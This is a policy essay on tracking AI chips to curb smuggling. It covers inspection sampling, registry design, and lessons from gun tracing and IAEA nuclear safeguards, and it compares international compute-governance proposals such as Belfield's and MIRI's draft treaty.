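CNAS would like to limit smuggling to China to tens or hundreds of chips a year, but its plan for 460 inspections is designed to detect the smuggling of 10,000. Finding evidence of 500 missing chips with the same 90 percent confidence would take about 4,600 inspections every six months, 20 times the planned rate.

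### What can spoil the sample

The calculation assumes that the inspector always recognises a missing chip. If a dummy or a false label fools the inspector half the time, detecting a 1 percent loss takes 598 checks instead of 299.

Inspectors will also be tempted to save time by checking all eight chips in each server they visit. If whole servers are missing, the other seven checks add almost nothing. If 1 percent of servers are missing, a random sample of 38 servers has only a 32 percent chance of including one of them, even though it covers 304 chips.

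Mistakes in the registry cause the opposite problem, false alarms. Suppose 0.5 percent of entries are wrong because owners forgot to report a sale or a dead chip. A sample of 299 will then contain one or two "missing" chips on average even if nobody has smuggled anything. Someone has to investigate each one before BIS can say how many chips are really gone.

CNAS considers inspection visits the best method but suggests a cheaper one, in which owners mail the selected chip to one of 30 American commercial offices around the world. An officer would check the ID, look for tampering and return the chip within a day or two. CNAS assumes that smugglers couldn't get a chip back from China or Russia in time without being noticed. But someone could carry a single chip in a suitcase on the flight from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur, which takes about four hours. The deadline for sending in a chip would therefore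 have to be very short, which would be hard on honest owners.

Removing a chip also interrupts work, though data centres already replace faulty ones. CNAS expected such replacements to outnumber inspections by 10 to 100 times. At the measured failure rate of 0.45 percent, the ratio would be about nine to one, so the extra work would still be modest for a large data centre. The interruption would affect a university with one server much more. CNAS would keep 100 spare chips to lend to such owners.

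### Choosing whom to inspect

Inspectors need far fewer checks if they have some idea where to look. Suppose 990,000 of the million chips belong to established cloud companies and 10,000 belong to new or little-known firms. If the eight missing chips are among the 10,000, about 3,100 checks give a 95 percent chance of finding one, compared with 312,000 for the whole registry. At CNAS's prices, those 3,100 checks would cost around $1.6 million. That is still a lot of money for one server, but the same checks would also test every other firm in the group.

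The registry itself would reveal some warning signs, such as several new companies sharing a telephone number or a firm reselling every server within a month. Other signs, such as a business with no obvious use for AI chips or a warehouse with too little electricity to run them, would have to come from elsewhere. Company-1, Janford Realtor and Megaspeed each showed at least one sign of this kind before the authorities acted.

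BIS can also misjudge which companies are suspicious. Megaspeed advertised itself as an Nvidia Cloud Partner, which might have put it on a list of trusted holders. BIS should keep making some random checks on everyone, so that a good reputation never exempts a company from inspection. A careful small buyer would use a front company that behaves like an ordinary engineering firm and never resells anything, and that company would probably stay in the low-risk group.

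### What gun tracing has achieved

The United States has used a chain of custody to trace guns for decades. When police recover a gun, the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) gives the manufacturer the serial number and asks who bought it, then asks the wholesaler and then the shop. A dealer has 24 hours to answer. ATF has identified a retail buyer in roughly three-quarters of recent traces, even though a 1986 law forbids the federal government to set up a central register of gun owners. This suggests that investigators could trace many chips through records kept by Nvidia, Dell and their distributors, as long as the law required those companies to answer quickly.

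Police can usually trace a gun only to the person who bought it from a shop, because federal law doesn't require private owners to record resales. The person found with the gun is often someone else. A chip registry that covered only manufacturers and large sellers would likewise lose track of chips once they were resold, so it has to include second-hand sales.

Tracing has been better at finding risky sellers. ATF reported in 2000 that 1.2 percent of dealers accounted for 57 percent of the guns it had traced to active dealers. Big shops sell more guns, so a high count doesn't prove wrongdoing, but inspectors can use it to decide where to start. In 1999 a shop near Milwaukee that led the country in such traces stopped selling cheap handguns. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University found that the number of its recently sold guns turning up in crimes then fell by 73 percent, and the number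 of new crime guns in Milwaukee fell by 44 percent. This was only one shop, and other things may have changed at the same time, but it is fair evidence that tracing can identify a seller whose choices greatly affect the supply of crime guns.

American police recover hundreds of thousands of guns a year and start a trace on each one. Hardly anyone recovers AI chips from North Korea or a terrorist group, which weakens the comparison between chips and guns. Random inspections are meant to make up for this by checking whether chips are where they should be, but a missing chip reveals only its last known holder, not its user. If a soldier or customs officer did find a smuggled chip, a registry could identify its last known holder within minutes.

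### Who would keep the records?

| | Access to data | Independence | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS | Can demand reports by law and already receives licence applications | No sales to protect, but subject to political pressure | An obvious target for foreign spies |
| Nvidia and the server makers | Know the serial numbers and their own buyers, but can't compel resellers to report | Would have to report their own customers | Already protect such records, but rivals wouldn't want to share theirs |
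| An office shared with allies | Could add factory and customs records from Taiwan and others | Less dependent on one government | More people and networks with access |
| A private clearing house | Only what its members or the law provide | Depends on who pays for it | Could specialise in security, but would hold everything in one place |

BIS has the strongest legal powers but the weakest capacity. CSIS's *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls* puts BIS's staff at fewer than 600, and they have to cover every kind of controlled technology. The long delay in blacklisting Megaspeed suggests that BIS isn't fully independent either.

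Manufacturers have most of the data on the first sale of each chip, and Nvidia could start a registry immediately. But Nvidia's public assurances about Megaspeed show why a seller shouldn't decide on its own whether a missing chip is worth reporting.

A clearing house could collect reports from the buyer and seller in each sale, check that they match, and send BIS the cases that don't. If sellers paid a fee fixed by law, no single company could threaten to withdraw its money. BIS would still have to order the inspections, since a private firm can't punish an owner who refuses one. An office run jointly by allied governments would be more useful in Malaysia or Taiwan, where American officials need local help, but those governments would need years to agree on its rules.

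The best arrangement is probably a clearing house under contract to BIS, with an outside auditor who can see every unresolved case. The auditor would make it harder for BIS to ignore a warning about a politically connected company. BIS could begin by adding serial numbers to the monthly export reports it now collects.

### Costs, secrets and small owners

The cost is modest for a programme aimed at large diversions. CNAS estimates that a pilot would cost less than $1 million and a full programme $10 million to $12 million a year. It says the full programme could inspect 30,000 chips, but its estimate covers at most 5,000 inspections. At $200 each, 30,000 inspections would raise the total to nearly $17 million. That is still cheap for a registry of tens of millions of chips, and would buy only about 60 H100 servers at the 2024 price.

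Large owners would worry more about commercial secrets, as they would with the record that the Chip Security Act allows. Belfield recalls that American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the treaty banning biological weapons because they feared losing trade secrets. He would limit inspectors to randomly chosen chips or racks. Shavit suggests that owners who don't want inspectors in their buildings could remove the server's storage and send the server to a neutral site.

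The database would also be valuable to thieves. A criminal group could use it to find a million-dollar server in a poorly guarded office, and a foreign government could use it to plan an attack on a rival's data centres. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people from its personnel office. The registry's operator could store owners' names and addresses separately from the serial numbers and make it hard for any one employee to download both. This would reduce the damage from a theft, but it would also slow the searches for shared addresses and telephone numbers that make the registry useful.

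Small owners would have the most reason to resent the scheme, since most are honest and few have compliance staff. But registering a chip is much less trouble than producing it for inspection. A seller such as Dell already knows the serial number and the buyer's name, so it could file the entry for a clinic or a university in seconds. The owner would have to update the entry only after moving, selling or scrapping the server. It would be sensible to spare small owners most routine inspections but still require all of them to register. Then, if 40 companies sharing one address each bought a server, BIS could see all 40 purchases together.

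### Chips already sold

Every month of delay leaves more chips outside the registry. CNAS estimated in 2023 that about a million controlled chips were already abroad, and Nvidia has since expected to sell more than six million AI chips worldwide in a single year. Shavit expected older chips to matter less as newer ones became faster. This is true for a company that wants to train the best model, but much less true for a group that wants to run a downloaded one, since a single old H100 server may be enough. If chips kept failing at 0.45 percent a year, about 98 percent of them would still work after five years.

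BIS could add many of these chips to the registry by requiring owners to register them before resale, and Nvidia could ask for registration before a repair or software update. An amnesty for owners with incomplete paperwork would help, because a small company that bought a used server in good faith may not know where it came from. BIS would have to limit the amnesty to missing paperwork, or smugglers could use it to give stolen or diverted chips a clean history. Unregistered chips would also become harder to sell openly, though this would do little to deter buyers on the black market.

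In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute finds that old chips would weaken a registry even against large projects. Rahman studied how developers might escape monitoring by training one model on small groups of chips at many sites. This wastes computing power, so they would need more chips in total, and a registry that covered most chips would make the extra ones harder to obtain unnoticed. Rahman rates a registry with location checks as highly effective against non-state developers and moderately effective against states. These ratings are judgements rather than test results, and they apply to developers trying to train large models, not to a group with one server.

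Developers can also mix different kinds of chip in the same training run. A small state could therefore buy and register some new chips and pass every inspection, while running the rest of the training on older chips that appear in no record.

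## An international tracking body and the nuclear example

A US-run registry would need other governments to let inspectors in, and several object to enforcing American law. An international body might meet less resistance. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, which checks that governments don't divert nuclear material from power stations and laboratories to weapons. Belfield counts 178 of the UN's 193 member states as IAEA members.

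### How the IAEA accounts for nuclear material

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA inspections. Each government declares what nuclear material it has and where. Plant operators keep accounts and regularly compare them with what they can measure:

unaccounted-for material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

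Suppose a plant starts the year with 400 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg and ships 280 kg. It should have 420 kg left. If it measures only 417 kg, 3 kg are unaccounted for. Somebody may have stolen them, but they may also be stuck in the pipes, or the scales may be slightly wrong. Inspectors check the books and repeat some of the measurements.

Between visits, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) relies on seals and cameras. Inspectors check whether a container's seal has been broken, which would show that someone had opened it. If the seal is intact, they don't have to measure the contents again. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites IAEA figures of over 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals.

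The agency's goals are based on the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a country could make one bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235. The deadline for detecting a loss depends on how quickly a country could turn the material into a weapon. The deadline is one month for separated plutonium or fresh highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium.

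Measurement error is a serious problem at large plants. Japan's Rokkasho plant is designed to separate about 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, and an error of 1 percent would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Chip inspectors would not have this problem because chips can be counted exactly, so any gap in the accounts would mean a missing chip or a mistake in the records.

A significant quantity of chips is harder to define. Eight H100s can run a powerful open-weight model on the day they arrive, so no realistic inspection deadline would be short enough. About 1,400 could train a model like DeepSeek-V3.2 in 90 days, so a three-month deadline would be slightly too long, because the owner could copy the finished model to a disk before the inspectors came.

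The number of chips needed would also keep falling, whereas the amount of plutonium in a bomb depends on physics and hardly changes. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability drops by a factor of three each year. On that trend, 1,400 chips would become about 470 after one year and 160 after two.

### What Iraq left out

Iraq was an early member of the NPT. IAEA inspectors visited its nuclear centre at Tuwaitha about twice a year and found the declared material in place. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Iraqi scientists had done some of the work at Tuwaitha, in buildings that the earlier inspectors did not routinely enter.

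The earlier inspectors had checked only what Iraq declared, and had done so correctly. A chip registry would have the same weakness, because inspectors could find every registered chip in a country and still miss a warehouse of smuggled ones. They would need import records, electricity figures or an informant to find those.

Iraq also tried to exploit the time between inspections. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it began a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from declared reactor fuel and make a bomb before inspectors noticed, but the Gulf War interrupted the work.

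In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, which requires countries to declare much more, including uranium mines, factories that make centrifuge parts, and exports of sensitive equipment. Inspectors can visit other locations at 24 hours' notice, or at two hours' notice for a building on a site they are already visiting. They can also take samples from walls and floors. More than 140 countries have brought the protocol into force, but joining is voluntary, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

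Discovering a violation doesn't necessarily stop it. In 1992 the IAEA's samples contradicted North Korea's account of how much plutonium it had separated. North Korea refused a special inspection, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. UN sanctions have not ended its programme. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this failure but still consider the NPT and the IAEA the most successful model for preventing catastrophic misuse of nuclear technology. They are probably right, though the treaty has worked best with countries that had something to lose by leaving it.

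### The Khan network and Resolution 1540

The NPT was written for governments, but a private market in nuclear technology developed in the 1980s. A. Q. Khan, who had led Pakistan's uranium enrichment work, ran a network that supplied centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Pakistan has never joined the treaty. Many of Khan's suppliers were private companies and engineers in Europe, Asia and Africa.

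In October 2003, Western governments had a ship called the BBC China diverted on its way from Dubai to Libya, and found centrifuge parts on board made by a Malaysian company, Scomi Precision Engineering. The company said it thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry, and Malaysian police largely accepted this. Smugglers of AI chips allegedly use similar methods today, naming a plausible buyer, stating a false end use and shipping through a port that handles a lot of legitimate trade.

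Nuclear accounting could not have exposed the shipment, because the parts contained no nuclear material. Western intelligence services had spent years infiltrating the network. A chip-tracking body would also depend on tips from intelligence services, and it would have to persuade them that it could keep their secrets.

The UN Security Council responded in April 2004 with Resolution 1540, which binds every member state. Governments must prohibit non-state groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and must control the related materials through accounting, physical protection, border checks and export laws. A committee reviews their reports and arranges help for those that need it, but it can't punish anyone.

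Malaysia passed its Strategic Trade Act in 2010 largely to meet the resolution's obligations, and now uses the act to require export permits for AI chips. But the act came six years after the resolution. An AI chip sold when a similar resolution passed could be several generations old before every country had a law to control it.

Resolution 1540 does not mention AI chips, but its definition of related materials includes equipment on national control lists that could be used to design the weapons it covers. A government could argue that AI chips fit this description, though others would reply that ordinary computers do too. A new resolution would be clearer. Russia could veto it, but might accept one limited to non-state groups, since that would not restrict its own purchases.

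### Four proposals for chips

The proposals have different purposes. Al Ramiah and colleagues, whose paper is subtitled "Building the Pause Button", want governments to be able to halt dangerous training runs. Belfield wants common safety standards for the most advanced AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want rival powers to deter one another from seeking dominance through AI and to keep chips away from terrorists. Scher and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), drafted a treaty to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, which they define as AI capable of destroying humanity.

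| | Members | Powers | What is counted | After a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | A treaty organisation, or a group of the main chip-producing countries | Set standards, keep a registry, audit factories and data centres | Chipmaking tools, factory output, each powerful chip and its owners | National authorities seize chips or impose sanctions; suppliers withhold updates and parts |
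| Belfield | Most likely the United States and its allies | Set safety standards, monitor AI projects, share benefits | Advanced chips, large data centres and training runs | Members stop selling the country large quantities of advanced chips until it complies |
| Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang | No single agency; states act in their own interest | Export controls and measures against smuggling | The location of AI chips | States may sabotage a rival's threatening AI project |
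| Scher and colleagues | Open to all countries; the United States and China form the first council | Approve transfers, inspect sites, monitor use, order chips switched off | Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, new chips, larger training runs | Closer monitoring, loss of chips, sanctions and, as a last resort, force |

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023) proposes a related agency that would count computation as well as control hardware. Companies would report how much computing their AI systems used, and the agency could lower the legal limit as software improved. This would keep up with changes in AI better than a fixed number of chips would, but the agency would have to trust reports from inside the machines.

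Belfield's system would be the easiest to start. His "Secure Chips Agreement" copies the NPT's rule against exporting nuclear material to countries that don't accept safeguards. He thinks only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea need to participate actively, because companies there control the essential steps of production. Losing access to chips is a severe penalty for a country that wants to train the best models. It works poorly against a group that buys one server, since nobody would cut off a whole country because a gang there had obtained eight chips.

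Al Ramiah and colleagues would give every powerful chip a cryptographic identity at the factory and record each later owner. They accept that the tracking body they propose might have no formal authority over governments, so it would rely on customs officers to seize chips and suppliers to cut off offenders. Cutting off supply should work against a reseller who needs new stock, but not against a front company that has already bought its server.

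Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that rival powers could keep AI chips from terrorists, as they have long done with fissile material, chemical weapons and biological agents. Their proposal would require the least of the great powers, because neither side would have to give up any of its own chips. They doubt that a treaty to halt AI would hold, since armies want the abilities it would forbid and each side would suspect the other of secret work. The rivals' shared interest in keeping chips from terrorists is a good argument for starting with non-state groups, but governments would still need a way to find out where the chips are.

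MIRI's draft would require by far the most information. Countries would have 120 days to submit a register of their larger clusters, with serial numbers where available, and would update it at least every 90 days. They would have to give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips and wait for approval. A broken chip would stay on the register until officials certified its destruction.

Yet even this draft would not cover some small buyers. Two servers with eight H100s each are exactly at the limit of 16, so their owner would not have to register them. One server with eight B300s would exceed the limit, because it is as fast as about 27 H100s. A group with two H100 servers could also fine-tune a model without reporting it. Fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen3 on a billion tokens takes about 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations, and the draft requires a report only above 10²², about 75 times as much.

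Scher and colleagues chose the limit partly because smaller clusters are hard to find. They think inspectors could easily find data centres with 100,000 chips and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect finding clusters to be quite difficult below 100. Governments would have to make "reasonable efforts" to notice anyone assembling a cluster above the limit from loose chips. They could also offer asylum to people who reported one, which might work better than satellites for finding small sites.

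The draft also requires its council to agree unanimously before inspectors can visit a suspected site, so either the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory. Under the tougher rule in the treaty banning chemical weapons, such a visit goes ahead unless three-quarters of the governing council vote against it. Even so, no country requested one in that treaty's first 25 years. Governments seem reluctant to accuse each other formally, perhaps because they fear being accused next.

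### Where the nuclear comparison holds

The best argument for the comparison is that so few companies can make AI chips. Belfield notes that each of the dual-use goods on the main nuclear export list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. Scher and colleagues estimate that TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips. They think only two or three factories can run the process used for most AI chips. Inspectors stationed at those factories could record nearly all of those chips.

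This advantage lasts only until the chips leave the factory. Scher and colleagues report that the IAEA monitors just over 700 declared nuclear facilities. A million chips would fill 125,000 eight-chip servers, and each server could end up in a different building.

Nuclear material also leaves evidence behind. In 2003 inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium in samples from the Kalaye Electric workshop in Tehran, even though Iran had recently renovated it. A week after smuggled servers are moved out of a room, only a few power sockets may remain. A satellite may detect the heat from a large cluster while it is running, but a single server uses only about as much power as a few kitchen ovens.

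Unlike a lump of plutonium, a chip can prove its own identity, though only while it is switched on and connected.

The inspector's work is harder still because ordinary businesses use AI chips lawfully. Highly enriched uranium in an ordinary office would be evidence of a crime, but an AI server there probably belongs to an architect or a software company. Belfield points out that advanced AI chips are fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips, so a tracking body could ignore the chips in phones, cars and washing machines. That keeps the registry small, but it doesn't help an inspector tell a good owner from a bad one. People can also use AI chips remotely from another continent, which isn't possible with plutonium.

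Companies replace AI chips within a few years, whereas plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years. Belfield concludes that states can't easily stockpile chips, so a country that loses its supply soon falls behind. This makes exclusion a stronger threat than it was against North Korea's nuclear programme, but only for buyers that need the newest chips.

Inspectors who arrive late also have less to recover with chips than with uranium. Seizing enriched uranium sets back the bomb programme that needed it, but if a government seizes chips after a training run, their owner may already have sent copies of the model to other countries.

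### China as supplier and partner

China is not among the members Belfield considers likely, and it makes its own AI chips. If it ever makes more than its own developers want, North Korea or Iran could buy chips from China without going through the American supply chain. Pakistan caused a similar problem for the NPT. It had enrichment technology but had not joined the treaty, so it was not bound by the rules that applied to its customers.

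China's record as a supplier gives some cause for concern. The Chinese telecoms company ZTE pleaded guilty in 2017 to illegally sending American equipment to Iran, and settled American charges over shipments to North Korea. These cases don't prove that Beijing ordered the shipments, or that Chinese companies have sold AI chips to either country.

China has also supported controls. It voted for Resolution 1540 and for the 2017 UN sanctions on North Korea, which cover computers. But it abstained in 2024 when Russia vetoed renewing the UN panel that monitored those sanctions. China seems to accept restrictions on North Korea in principle but to care less about whether anyone enforces them.

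A country linked to the spread of nuclear weapons technology can later join the arrangements that control it. Libya handed over bomb designs that it had bought from Khan's network, and parts of them were reportedly in Chinese. China had joined the NPT in 1992, and in 2004 it joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear exports. Its membership gave other governments a common rule to cite in disputes about its dealings with Pakistan, though it did not settle all of them.

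Belfield gives three reasons why China might stay out of an AI agency: its rivalry with the United States, its objections to the chip controls, and American fears of espionage. China's objections to the controls are probably the hardest to overcome, because American officials want tracking partly to keep chips from China, and China has little reason to help with that. Belfield replies that his agreement would at least let China regain access to chips by meeting safety standards. This argument was stronger in 2024 than it is now, because since January 2026 the United States has considered applications to sell H200 chips to China without any such agreement.

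An agreement limited to other buyers would avoid this problem. The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI in September 2026, where they could discuss one. Each could promise to investigate when the other reported a suspected sale to a terrorist group or to North Korea. They could exchange the names of front companies and the serial numbers of seized servers without revealing where their own armies kept their chips. China might leave out Russia and Iran, with which it has close relations, but the agreement would still be worth having.

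It would also be much quicker than a full agency. Belfield notes that the IAEA did not settle its model agreement on inspections until the early 1970s, about 13 years after its founding. A chip agency that began work in 2027 and moved at the same speed would not have its inspection rules until 2040.

Taiwan would complicate any treaty with China, which claims the island. The IAEA faced a similar difficulty with Taiwan, which is not a party to the NPT but accepts inspections through an arrangement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chips. China might agree, though it has more at stake in TSMC's factories than in Taiwan's reactors.

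### Sovereignty and power

Governments will object to foreign inspectors in buildings where their banks, ministries and armed forces keep data. Scher and colleagues point out that American nuclear plants already have resident government inspectors, but those inspectors work for the US government. A better reply is that chip inspectors don't need to read any files. Under the MIRI draft, sensitive sites would have more automatic monitoring and less foreign access. Checking only serial numbers would be even less intrusive.

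An international body might reduce the problem for some countries. Malaysia refuses to enforce "unilateral" export controls but recognises UN sanctions. Its officials could more easily hand records to an agency Malaysia had joined, under rules it had accepted, than to an American agent.

MIRI's rules on leaving are much harder to reconcile with sovereignty. Its draft requires a year's notice, compared with three months under the NPT, and during that year the country must give up or disable its larger clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. If the country later seemed to be developing superintelligence, other members could attack its data centres. These rules are meant to prevent a repeat of North Korea's withdrawal, but many governments would refuse to join a treaty on those terms. Some would also fear that a powerful member might exaggerate a threat to justify an attack. The draft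 requires a review of each attack, but the reviewing council includes the two countries most able to carry one out.

The same two countries would receive all the technical body's information, unfiltered. If Brazil declared where its chips were, American and Chinese intelligence agencies would both have the list. The IAEA spreads power more widely, with a board of 35 countries on which no member has a veto.

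Scher and colleagues answer that no agreement can work without the United States and China. They also argue that the alternative is more dangerous because control of a superintelligence might fall to between one and ten people. Readers who expect superintelligence soon may find this argument persuasive, but it does not justify giving the same powers to a body that only has to stop chips from reaching terrorists and sanctioned states. Such a body could leave owners' names in national registries and ask for them only when a chip went missing.

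### Unequal access for poorer countries

The NPT recognises five nuclear-armed states and bars its other members from acquiring nuclear weapons. Belfield accepts that critics could object to a similar inequality in a chip agreement, and expects that the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent limits on their purchases. Those two countries have money and influence, but a poorer country could find that rich ones had written the rules before it had bought its first cluster.

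MIRI's draft is fairer than the NPT in one respect, because the United States and China would have to obey the same limits on training as everyone else. Its practical demands would still burden poor countries more. Larger clusters might have to be within 12 hours' travel of an airport with international flights, so that inspectors could reach them. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a bigger data centre and use them remotely, which would be a much more serious problem for a university with an unreliable internet connection than for one in Frankfurt.

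Belfield responds by proposing an agency that, like the IAEA, would both monitor a technology and help countries use it. The IAEA helps countries use nuclear technology in medicine, farming and power generation, and his agency would help members gain access to AI. He cites French proposals for a €500 million fund for AI in the public interest and a scheme to pay for computing in developing countries. Aguirre would offer technical support to countries that sign, and Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest international funding for inspections that governments can't afford.

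These promises would be more convincing if the funding arrived at the same time as the rules. Even if the whole €500 million went on hardware, it would buy only about 2,000 eight-chip H100 servers at the 2024 price, fewer than Company-1 allegedly claimed to have in its three warehouses. Guaranteeing public universities and hospitals an answer to any small order within 30 days would cost much less. It would also give honest buyers a reason to register their chips, and a government with many honest buyers on record would more easily notice an unfamiliar one.
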